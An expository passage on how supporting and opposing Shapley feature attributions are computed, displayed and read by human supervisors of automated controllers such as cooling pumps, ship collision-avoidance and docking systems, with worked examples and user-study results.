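# Supporting and opposing feature attributions as explanations for human supervisors of automated systems

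## The supervisor's task and how good judgement is measured

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input changed an automated system's output in a particular case. Designers use these numbers to explain individual decisions, usually in a bar chart or a few sentences of text. In most cases, some inputs push the system towards its decision and others push against it. An explanation is two-sided if it shows both kinds of input and one-sided if it shows only those that favour the decision.

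Some readers of these explanations supervise automated equipment, such as an operator in a control room where a program starts and stops the pumps, or an officer on a ship that steers itself. The supervisor can let a decision stand or override it. Very few experiments have directly tested whether seeing the reasons for and against a decision helps supervisors do this well. A direct test would include signed attributions, more than one display format and a supervised controller in the same study. Most of the evidence comes from related situations, and how far it applies here depends on what the supervisor's job is and how researchers score it.

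### What the supervisor does

A controller is an automated system that chooses actions from measured inputs, called features. For a controller that runs a drainage station, these might be the water level, the inflow, the temperature of the pump motors and the price of electricity. Suppose it decides to start a second pump. The operator's screen shows the state of the station, the decision and perhaps an explanation that the high water level and rising inflow counted towards starting the pump, while a warm motor counted against it. The water level and inflow then have supporting attributions, and the motor temperature has an opposing one. Software typically calculates attributions by comparing the controller's output with and without a feature, starting from a baseline such as the average output over past cases. The operator considers all this along with whatever else they know, and accepts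 or overrides the decision.

Attributions describe the controller, and only indirectly the station. If the level sensor has jammed at a high reading, the explanation will correctly list the water level as the main reason for starting the pump, but the decision will still be wrong. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) argues that a display must, at a minimum, convey the current state of the world, how and why the automation interprets it as it does, and where that interpretation departs from the world. Attributions help with the automation's interpretation, but to catch the jammed sensor the operator also needs something to compare its reading with, such as a second gauge.

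Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, set up almost exactly this task for ships. Their simulated collision-avoidance system alerts a supervisor to a risky encounter and proposes a course and speed, and the supervisor approves the proposal or takes control of the vessel. The system gives every candidate manoeuvre a penalty and proposes the one with the lowest penalty. The penalty is the sum of seven components, including collision risk, compliance with the traffic rules at sea and deviation from the planned course. Because it is a sum, anyone can compare the proposal with an alternative and see which components favour each.

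The explanation in the study gave only the component on which the proposal improved most over the alternative, and left out every component on which the alternative did better. Jose and colleagues chose this to avoid overloading the user. They also produced the explanations some time before the manoeuvre, since a supervisor needs time to take one in. Only four marine officers took part, so the study is more useful for describing the task than for measuring judgement.

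The supervisor's task depends heavily on whether the controller waits for an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person as "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they monitor and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and review performance in aggregate. Doing nothing blocks the action when the supervisor is in the loop but lets it through when they are on the loop. In the second case, a log of "accepted" decisions will include some that nobody looked at. Explanations of single decisions are of little use to a person over the loop, who does not judge decisions one at a time.

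Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. To intervene, the overseer has to recognise that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. An explanation can help only with recognising the need, because it cannot provide a working override or the time to use it. Jalaeian and colleagues recall the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control, and 346 people died in two crashes. Gaube and colleagues note that intervening is also risky, because an overseer can introduce errors that the system would not have made.

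### Supervision compared with taking advice

Much of the research on explanations studies people who make their own decisions with advice from an AI system, rather than people who supervise one. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system. The participant first answers a question, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, then sees the system's answer, perhaps with its reasons, and may revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was correct and rejected it when it was wrong. In twenty of the studies, participants decided before seeing the advice. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and seven simulated the AI system instead of using a real one.

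An advice-taker already has an answer when they see the system's. A supervisor usually sees the controller's decision first and has to find reasons to doubt it, often while attending to other equipment. An advice-taker who rejects the advice can also keep their own answer, whereas a supervisor who overrides the controller has to control the pump or the ship some other way, sometimes by hand.

The supervised process also continues after each decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to Sheridan's diagrams of robotic control, in which the result of an action returns to the sensors, and argues that decision systems lack this return path. At the drainage station, an override changes the readings the controller uses for its next decision. When a study participant works through a series of unrelated loan applications, a decision on one has no effect on the next.

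Some supervisors work much like advice-takers. For example, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes arrangements at lower levels of automation in which the AI system offers specific advisories that the operator can accept, reject or modify. Results from advice experiments probably carry over best to telling right output from wrong, since supervisors and advice-takers share that problem, and worst to questions of attention, time pressure or the effect of a default.

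### Trust, reliance and the trouble with accuracy

Trust is an attitude, the supervisor's expectation in an uncertain situation that the controller will do its job. Reliance is the supervisor's behaviour in accepting or overriding the controller's decisions. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong decision, and under-reliance means overriding a right one. Over-trust is trust beyond what the system's reliability warrants. By these definitions, a good supervisor discriminates between right and wrong decisions, accepting the right ones and overriding the wrong ones. Someone can rely on a controller more or less without discriminating any better.

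The most common score in experiments is accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct. In the review, 16 of the 22 studies report it. In an invented example of what accuracy can hide, a controller makes 100 decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong. A supervisor judges them all, once without an explanation and once with one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
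| Right decisions overridden (under-reliance) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions accepted (over-reliance) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 78 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, so the explanation would look like a success in an experiment that reported only accuracy. But the supervisor now accepts 70% of the wrong decisions instead of 50%. Accuracy still rises because right decisions outnumber wrong ones four to one, and eight fewer needless overrides outweigh four more missed errors. A supervisor who accepted every decision without reading it would score 80%, higher than the attentive supervisor without an explanation, but would catch no errors. Lumbroso (2026) makes the related point in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that when oversight requires only approval or rejection, a person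 who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it.

The explanation's value depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong decision does more than twice the harm of overriding a right one, the supervisor in the example was better off without the explanation. On a ship, accepting a wrong decision may lead to a collision and overriding a right one to a needless turn, so the ratio is likely to be well above two. The explanation's value also depends on how often the controller is right. If the supervisor's acceptance rates stayed the same but the controller were right only 60 times in 100, the explanation would lower accuracy from 71% to 69%.

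Accuracy mixes together how well supervisors tell right decisions from wrong ones and how readily they accept decisions in general. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, measures the two separately, as sensitivity and the criterion. Let H be the share of right decisions that the supervisor accepts and F the share of wrong decisions that the supervisor accepts. Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where Z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The criterion is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the criterion to advice-taking, where a negative value means a general readiness to accept advice, whatever its quality.

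In the example, d′ rises only slightly, from 1.04 to 1.12, while c falls from −0.52 to −1.08. The explanation mainly made the supervisor accept more decisions, 90 instead of 78. When the controller is usually right, accepting more decisions is enough to raise accuracy.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a real experiment with this sort of result. In it, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with no help and others with various forms of support from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they declared a theme present. The estimated shift in the criterion was 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues. A word puzzle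 is very different from control-room work, and the criterion here is for seeing a theme rather than for accepting a controller's decision. Still, the study shows that people can be equally accurate overall while making a different mix of errors.

A 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues is closer to the invented case. According to Lumbroso's summary, explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, perhaps because reasons make even a wrong answer seem more plausible.

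Some other common measures do no better than accuracy. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report how often people agreed with the AI system, and eight report how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure depends on whether the advice was correct. More refined measures track separately how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who started out right rejected wrong advice. These measures avoid attributing agreement to the system's advice when a person had already reached the same answer alone. However, they require people to answer before seeing the advice, which supervisors normally don't do. For supervision, the practical substitute is to compare results with and without the explanation, counting right and wrong decisions separately, as in the table.

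Questionnaires cannot replace those counts. Twenty of the 22 studies also asked participants to rate things such as their trust, their confidence or the usefulness of the advice. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI system more followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Agreement is also the wrong target. With the explanation, the supervisor in the table might well report more trust and satisfaction than without it, because they found fewer reasons to object, and the ratings would not show that four of the extra acceptances were mistakes.

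### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can monitor them, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Article 14 sets no limit on the share of wrong decisions that a supervisor may let through, and *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that even the duty to enable awareness of over-reliance will be difficult to enforce.

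## How supporting and opposing attributions are computed

To interpret a signed attribution, a supervisor needs to know which output it refers to and which baseline it starts from. The designer chooses both, and changing either can turn a supporting attribution into an opposing one even if the controller stays the same. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a controller that adds up its inputs.

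### A controller that adds up its inputs

Suppose a controller calculates a score and starts a second cooling pump if the score reaches 0.5. The score rises by 0.03 for each degree of water temperature and by 0.01 for each megawatt of forecast load, and it falls by 0.004 for each euro in the electricity price. The baseline is 0.40, the score when all three features are at their averages.

In a linear model like this one, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from its baseline value:

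φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If the water is 10 degrees warmer than average, temperature gets an attribution of 0.03 × 10 = +0.30. A load forecast 10 megawatts above average gets +0.10, and a price 50 euros above average gets −0.20. Together they raise the score from 0.40 to 0.60, so the pump starts. Temperature and load support the decision, and price opposes it.

Price has a negative weight, so a below-average price supports starting the pump. When electricity is 50 euros cheaper than average, the price attribution is +0.20.

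### The Shapley formula

Few learned controllers are this simple. Warm water may matter more when a heavy load is on its way, and then the effect of temperature depends on whether the load forecast is already in the calculation. Lloyd Shapley solved the general version of this problem in 1953, for players in a game who have to divide a joint payoff. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the features as the players and the controller's output as the payoff. The attribution of feature i is then

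φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

- F is the set of all features, and |F| is how many there are.
- C is a set of features that leaves out i. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(C) is the controller's expected output given the actual values of the features in C and no information about the rest.
- v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) is the change in that output when feature i joins the set.
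- The fraction is a weight. If the features join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the features in C come before i. (The exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.)

A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average effect over all the orders in which the features can be added. The attributions always add up to the output minus the baseline, v(F) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.

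Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions. The attributions must add up as just described. A feature that never changes the output must get zero, and two features that always have the same effect must get the same attribution. If an output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the result with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and the third party holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit. The conditions make the division fair in this sense, but they don't guarantee that it is useful to a supervisor.

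### The second cooling pump, worked in full

Now suppose that the pump controller adds a further 0.10 to its score when high temperature (T) and a high load forecast (L) occur together. Electricity price (P) works as before. The expected score then depends on which features are known:

| Known features | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| T | 0.70 |
| L | 0.50 |
| P | 0.20 |
| T and L | 0.90 |
| T and P | 0.50 |
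| L and P | 0.30 |
| T, L and P | 0.70 |

Three features can join in six orders. Each row below gives the change in the score as each feature joins.

| Order | T | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, L, P | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| T, P, L | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| L, T, P | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| L, P, T | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| P, T, L | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| P, L, T | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
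| Average (Shapley value) | +0.35 | +0.15 | −0.20 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For temperature, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one other feature and 1/3 for the set with both, so the attribution is 0.30/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.35. The three attributions add up to 0.30, and 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, the controller's actual score.

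The attributions for temperature and load are each 0.05 higher than with the linear controller, which is half of the extra 0.10 they produce together. The attributions do not show that this increase comes from the combination of the two.

They also don't show which features would change the decision if removed. Without the load forecast, the score would be 0.50 and the pump would still start. Without the temperature, it would be 0.30 and the pump would stay off. Because attributions are measured from the baseline of 0.40 and not from the threshold of 0.5, their total can favour the opposite decision. If they added up to +0.05, the score would be 0.45 and the controller would leave the pump off, even though the features on balance pushed towards starting it.

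### Filling in the missing features

A real controller usually needs all its inputs, so the software has to fill in the missing ones to calculate v(C). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways to fill them in. An interventional calculation draws the missing values from past cases regardless of the known values, while a conditional calculation uses only cases that fit the known values. The two methods give the same result when the features are independent, but can differ widely when features are correlated, as they usually are.

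Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference between interventional and conditional calculations with a self-driving car that follows road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. Suppose the car uses only the arrows. For its right turn at the first junction, an interventional calculation gives the arrow +0.5 and the distance 0. A conditional calculation gives each +0.25, because "10 miles" appears only at the first junction and so reveals the turn as well as the arrow does.

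With the conditional method, an explanation can list an input that the controller ignores. A supervisor who suspects a faulty distance reading could wrongly conclude that it had affected the turn. The interventional method avoids this problem, but it runs the controller on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a heavy cooling load in a plant that is shut down. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional method to avoid such combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that any paper with Shapley attributions state which version it computes, and this would also be useful in a controller's manual.

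### Controllers that act over time

Many of the controllers in this literature come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its expected return is the average total reward it would collect from now on. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) pointed out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that researchers had been applying standard Shapley software to such controllers without working out what the results meant. Designers can explain the action the controller chooses, the return it actually achieves (its performance) or the return someone would predict for it, and each of these has its own attributions.

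The road-sign car shows how far apart they can be. Every turn costs the car 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. These are the attributions at the first junction, by the conditional method:

| Output explained | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Return achieved (performance) | 0 | 0 |
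| Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without the sign, the probability of a right turn is 0.5, since the car turns right at one of its two junctions. The sign raises it to 1, and the arrow and the distance share the increase. The return achieved does not depend on the sign, because the left and right routes from this junction are equally short. The predicted return without the sign is 8.5, the average for the two junctions. The sign shows that the car is at the farther one, which lowers the prediction to 8.

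The label "distance −0.25" next to the decision to turn right only means that the car still has a long way to go, but a supervisor who saw it would probably take it as a reason against turning right.

Attributions for performance can mislead in a similar way. In the 2023 paper, a simulated taxi has to pick up a passenger and then drive to a destination. Before the pickup, the destination has a negative attribution for performance because a taxi given the destination but not the passenger's location would be more likely to set off without the passenger. The negative value doesn't indicate a fault in the taxi's actual move, which is the best available. The attribution is useful to an engineer who wants to know which inputs the taxi needs, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to override its next move.

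### What the sign means

When the output is a quantity such as an angle, the sign of an attribution shows which direction the feature pushes the output. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes a controller that steers a simulated bicycle along a path. The researchers explained its steering angle with SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They counted angles to the left as positive, so a negative attribution means "more to the right". The opposite convention would reverse that meaning, but a negative attribution would still not mean "a reason against this decision". A ship-docking controller that sets thruster angles presents the same difficulty.

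The bicycle is a particularly awkward case because a rider must briefly steer right to lean into a left turn. When the path ahead bends left, the features describing the path get negative attributions, and the controller steers right. The bicycle then leans left, the lean gets a positive attribution, and the controller steers left. Both attributions are part of one correct left turn, so a display that coloured the negative ones red and labelled them "against" would give the supervisor a false alarm at the start of every bend.

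The sign also depends on the baseline. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the output is x₁ − x₂² and x₂ is 4, so the x₂ term is −16. If past values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13, and the attribution of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. The model and the input are the same in both cases, and a small increase in x₂ would lower the output by the same amount. An attribution is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed. In the cooling plant, a baseline from a year when electricity was more expensive could turn today's price from an opposing feature into a supporting one.

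A feature that stays at its baseline gets no attribution, however important it is. The bicycle controller steers differently at different speeds, but speed got almost no attribution because the bicycle travelled at a constant 4 metres per second in the data used for the explanation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which one trained program always chose the same action and all of its attributions were negligible. A pump controller stuck on "start" would likewise show its supervisor no supporting or opposing features, because its output would never differ from the baseline.

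### Explaining the difference between two actions

If a controller has only two actions, the sign of an ordinary attribution already shows whether a feature supports or opposes an action, because anything that makes one action more likely makes the other less likely. In the road-sign car example, the arrow gets +0.25 for turning right and −0.25 for turning left.

This no longer works with three or more actions. Suppose the cooling controller can leave the second pump off or run it at half or full speed, and scores each option. Warm water adds 0.30 to the score for half speed and 0.50 to the score for full speed. If the controller chooses half speed, a plot of that option's score will show temperature as a supporting feature. But a supervisor wondering whether the pump should run at full speed needs to know that temperature counts against half speed by 0.20.

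The solution is to explain the difference between the two scores. Shapley's condition on weighted sums makes this easy, as *Shapley in Context* (2026) notes in its work on classifying financial text:

φᵢ(score of a − score of b) = φᵢ(score of a) − φᵢ(score of b)

Software that already calculates attributions for every action therefore only has to subtract action b's attributions from action a's. A positive difference means the feature supports a over b, and a negative difference means it opposes a. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the same approach to classifiers, using a different attribution method. Weight of evidence, a statistical measure covered in a later section, also compares two hypotheses directly. The baseline still matters, because if the controller scores half speed far above full speed in an average case, it might still choose half speed today even if every feature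 opposes it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to controllers that act over time. They subtracted the expected return of an alternative action from that of the best action and calculated Shapley values for the difference. In one test, a program moves towards a goal on a three-by-three grid, with its two coordinates as features. In one corner, the first coordinate has an attribution of +4.3 for the best move and +5.5 for the next-best move, so although it supports both, it opposes the best move by 1.2 in the comparison. The second coordinate favours the best move by 3.2, which outweighs this opposition.

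The result also depends on which alternative the best move is compared with. In another corner of the grid, all three alternatives are worse than the best move by 2 points of expected return, but the first coordinate gets 0 in the comparison with two of them and −1.1 in the comparison with the third. Shi and colleagues also average over all the alternatives, but the most useful comparison for a supervisor is probably with whatever would happen after an override, such as the pump staying off or the ship holding its course.

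Their method trains a new program for every set of features, and Beechey and colleagues warn that a program missing some of its inputs may behave quite differently from the original. Shi and colleagues reduce this risk by explaining only fully trained programs, in small simulated worlds. They did not test whether people understood the results.

Designers can also compare two actions by objective instead of by input. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes explanations that show what the chosen action gains or loses, compared with another action, on each type of reward. Jose and colleagues' ship system could produce such explanations from its penalties.

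### The compressed-air controller

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, studied a system much closer to the cooling plant. They trained a controller for three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air, using a simulation based on about two weeks of factory measurements. The controller's inputs are the system pressure, a demand forecast and each compressor's current level. On one representative day of factory data, it kept the pressure lower than the installed controller did and used about 4% less energy.

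The researchers used SHAP to explain the total output of all the compressors. A positive attribution therefore means that the feature pushed total output up, which supports the decision only when the controller is raising output. Explaining the total also hides some of what the controller does. If a feature shifted work from one compressor to another, its effects on the two would cancel out and its attribution could be close to zero.

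Bezold and colleagues examined nine individual decisions, which combined low, normal and high pressure with forecast demand of 0%, 50% and 100%. Low pressure and high forecast demand pushed output up, while high pressure and low forecast demand pushed it down. When pressure was low and forecast demand was zero, the two main inputs therefore pushed output in opposite directions. A supervisor would most want to see both sides in a case like this, and a one-sided explanation would have left out either the low pressure or the lack of demand.

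To summarize many decisions, the study averages the absolute value of each feature's attributions. Pressure generally ranks first, and the demand forecast for the next few seconds ranks second. These averages show how much a feature matters but lose the sign, so a feature that raises output half the time and lowers it the other half looks the same as one that always raises it.

Some of the attributions puzzled the researchers. When the fixed-speed compressor was off, its attribution tended to be toward lower total output, although one might expect an idle compressor to be a reason to produce more. The researchers guess that when demand is low, even this compressor's minimum output would be too much. An operator would have less time during a shift to work out such an explanation. The baseline may make such values harder to interpret, because it came from 1,024 randomly sampled states and not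 from the plant's normal operation.

The researchers also calculated attributions for a version of the controller trained for only five rounds. Its most influential input was the level of the first compressor, ahead of both pressure and forecast demand. They conclude that attributions are informative only if the controller has learned a sensible way of working. But the attributions may have been informative here too, since a barely trained controller may well respond to the wrong inputs, and it is useful to find that out. A person would notice the problem only if they already knew that pressure should come first. Part of this ranking also appeared in the fully trained version with the same setup, where the first compressor's level ranked above forecast demand, though below pressure. The researchers made this comparison for only one setup, and no operators took part in the study.

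### The cost of exact values

The pump example needed eight scores, one for each set of features. Each additional feature doubles that number, so 20 features need about a million scores and 36 need about 69 billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method is fast in every case. For models made of decision trees, however, the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates one version of the values exactly and quickly. For other models, software usually estimates the average from a sample of the orders or sets of features.

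For a controller that acts over time, each score can be an average over all the situations it might be in. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) avoid computing these averages directly by training neural networks to estimate the scores and the Shapley values. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can explain a new situation in a single step, which would suit a live display.

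They checked the estimates on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 possible states, small enough for exact calculation. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.1 per attribution, enough to make a weakly supporting feature look like an opposing one. They then ran the method on games with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training took about the same number of steps in all three, but nobody can calculate the exact values for games of this size, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown.

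In a variant of the method, Beechey and Şimşek replaced the network that estimates the scores with single random samples. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact scores. They also tried to keep the explanations up to date while the controller was still learning. Errors rose sharply whenever the controller's behaviour changed quickly if the explanation networks received only one or two updates per controller update, but stayed fairly low with ten or more.

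## Turning the same numbers into plots and sentences

The controller in the worked example starts the second cooling pump because its score of 0.70 is above the threshold of 0.50. The baseline is 0.40, and the attributions are +0.35 for water temperature, +0.15 for the load forecast and −0.20 for the electricity price. A screen could list these numbers, but designers usually draw them or put them into words. Each format makes some information easy to see and leaves the rest for the reader to work out.

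### Three plots of one decision

The simplest plot is a diverging bar chart, also known as a tornado plot. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) describes the usual layout, with positive attributions as bars to the right, negative ones as bars to the left, and longer bars for larger attributions. In the pump's chart, temperature is at the top with the longest bar, on the right. Price is next, on the left, followed by the load forecast, on the right. A reader can see at once that price is the only opposing feature and that it outweighs the load forecast.

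The sum is harder to see. The bars show neither the baseline nor the score, so the reader has to know the baseline and add both sides to it. The centre line, which stands for the baseline of 0.40, is also easy to misread. A supervisor who takes it for the threshold will think that any surplus on the right is enough to start the pump.

A waterfall plot does the addition for the reader, because each bar starts where the previous one ended. In the standard SHAP software, the reader starts from the baseline at the bottom and works up to the final score, with the smallest attributions first:

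| Bar, from the bottom up | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecast (+0.15) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Electricity price (−0.20) | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Water temperature (+0.35) | 0.35 | 0.70 |

A supervisor could misread the bars as a history of the decision, in which the load forecast lifts the score over the threshold, the price pulls it back under, and the temperature lifts it over again. If the bars came in the opposite order, the score would go to 0.75, then 0.55, then 0.70, and would never drop back below the threshold. The intermediate values also aren't real scores. When only the load forecast is known, the controller's expected score is 0.50, not 0.55, because the load forecast's attribution includes a share of its joint effect with temperature.

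A force plot shows the attributions and the final score on one horizontal scale. The supporting features form a block on the left that pushes the score up, and the opposing features form a block on the right that pushes it down. The blocks meet at the final score. For the pump, the supporting block runs from 0.20 to 0.70 and the opposing block from 0.70 to 0.90. Of the three plots, only this one directly shows the total for each side, which here is 0.50 supporting and 0.20 opposing.

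However, the supporting features are on the left, where a bar chart has the opposing ones. The outer ends of the blocks are at 0.20, the baseline plus the opposing attribution alone, and 0.90, the baseline plus the supporting attributions alone. A reader could also mistake this range for a margin of error on the score.

These plots don't normally show how reliable the inputs are. In the simpler version of the pump controller, which only adds up its inputs, a load forecast 10 megawatts above average has an attribution of +0.10. If the forecast could be wrong by up to 20 megawatts in either direction, the attribution could be anywhere from −0.10 to +0.30, so even its sign is uncertain.

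Wang and colleagues tried two remedies: drawing the spread of possible values on each bar, and recalculating the explanation so that uncertain inputs get smaller attributions and other inputs make up the difference. In an example about wine quality, uncertainty in the alcohol measurement reduced its attribution from +2.5 to +1.3. In their user study, showing the spread helped people understand the system but took them longer, while suppressing uncertain attributions improved trust, confidence and decisions. Suppression seems riskier for a supervisor, because it would make the sensor that needs checking look less important. The researchers' design reduces this risk by letting users switch back to the original values.

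### How well people read these plots

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested the three plots on 267 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The plots explained a model's price predictions for houses in Boston, based on 12 features such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant saw two houses, each with a different plot, and answered nine questions about each house. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four were about the direction of features' effects, and three required adding effects together.

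The researchers expected the waterfall and force plots to do better than the bar chart because they contain more information. The published regression results imply these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

| | Importance | Sign | Adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

The bar chart and the waterfall plot did not differ significantly overall, although the waterfall plot had a small advantage on the harder questions among people who saw it second. Participants did worst with the force plot, mainly when they saw it first. The gap was much smaller among those who had already used another plot, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the difficulty. Participants also rated the force plot as less informative.

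The low scores on sign are worrying for anyone who plans to show supervisors supporting and opposing features, but some of the questions were hard. One asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was that the plot cannot show this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. The pump example shows why they were wrong, because cheap electricity has a positive attribution there, yet a higher electricity price would lower the score.

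Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper, and not on the plot. The confusion is also understandable because results from some other methods can be read this way. LIME fits a simple linear model around the case in question, and its weights show roughly how the output would change if a feature changed. A bar chart of LIME weights can look exactly like one of Shapley values, so the label needs to identify the method.

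A follow-up with 279 people tested a waterfall plot that now ran from top to bottom and a force plot that now had its supporting features on the right. Neither change notably improved scores. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller than before, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. In the combined data from both studies, experience with graphs made no real difference to scores, and people who knew more about AI scored slightly lower. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots.

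This is evidence only about whether people can read the explanations correctly, which is the first thing a supervisor needs to do. The participants had plenty of time and no decision to accept or override. A supervisor who reads a plot correctly may still miss a wrong decision.

### Condensing the display for seafarers

A plot of a dozen features is already hard to read, and some controllers also have several outputs to explain. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) examines a neural network that docks a simulated ship in a model of Trondheim harbour. The network's nine state features describe the ship's position relative to the berth, its heading, its speed in three directions of motion, the nearest obstacle and whether the ship has touched anything. Its five outputs are the force and angle of each of the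 two rear thrusters and the force of the bow thruster.

To explain the network while it runs, the researchers approximated it with a linear model tree. The tree divides possible situations into regions and uses a weighted sum of the features in each region. The software multiplies each weight by the feature's current value to get the attributions, then scales them so that their absolute values add up to one. The contact feature matters only in training, so the tree omits it. The remaining eight features and five outputs give 40 attributions at every moment.

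Gjærum and colleagues designed one display for developers and another for seafarers. The developers' version plots the attributions, the ship's state and the thruster commands over time, and takes too long to study during docking. Seafarers know ships well but may not have the same analytical training. They also have other instruments to watch, little time, and a personal stake in the outcome. For them, the researchers reduced the 40 numbers to four:

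1. For each feature, the software adds up the absolute values of its attributions for the five outputs.
2. It then combines the features into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading.

The screen shows these four values beside a picture of the harbour and the ship, with the thruster commands drawn on the ship itself. This is much easier to take in, but the absolute values remove the signs. A large value for "obstacle" means that the obstacle strongly influenced the thrusters, but the seafarer can't tell whether it supported or opposed the manoeuvre.

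Keeping the signs would not have been simple, because a feature might push one thruster forwards and another backwards. Its signed attributions would then cancel out, as they could for the three compressors in the tool factory. One solution might be to explain the ship's total sideways force or turning moment instead of the separate thrusters. The sign would then at least match a term seafarers use, such as "turn to port".

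Gjærum and colleagues warn that a high attribution for velocity means that velocity mattered to the decision, not that the ship is moving fast. The attributions can also jump when the ship crosses from one region of the tree to another, even if it has barely moved. They describe the tree, not the network, although the tree's average errors were small, between 1.3% and 2.2% of each output's range. The researchers had not yet tested the display with seafarers.

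### From attributions to a sentence

A sentence holds fewer numbers than a plot, so the designer has to leave more out. There are five decisions to make.

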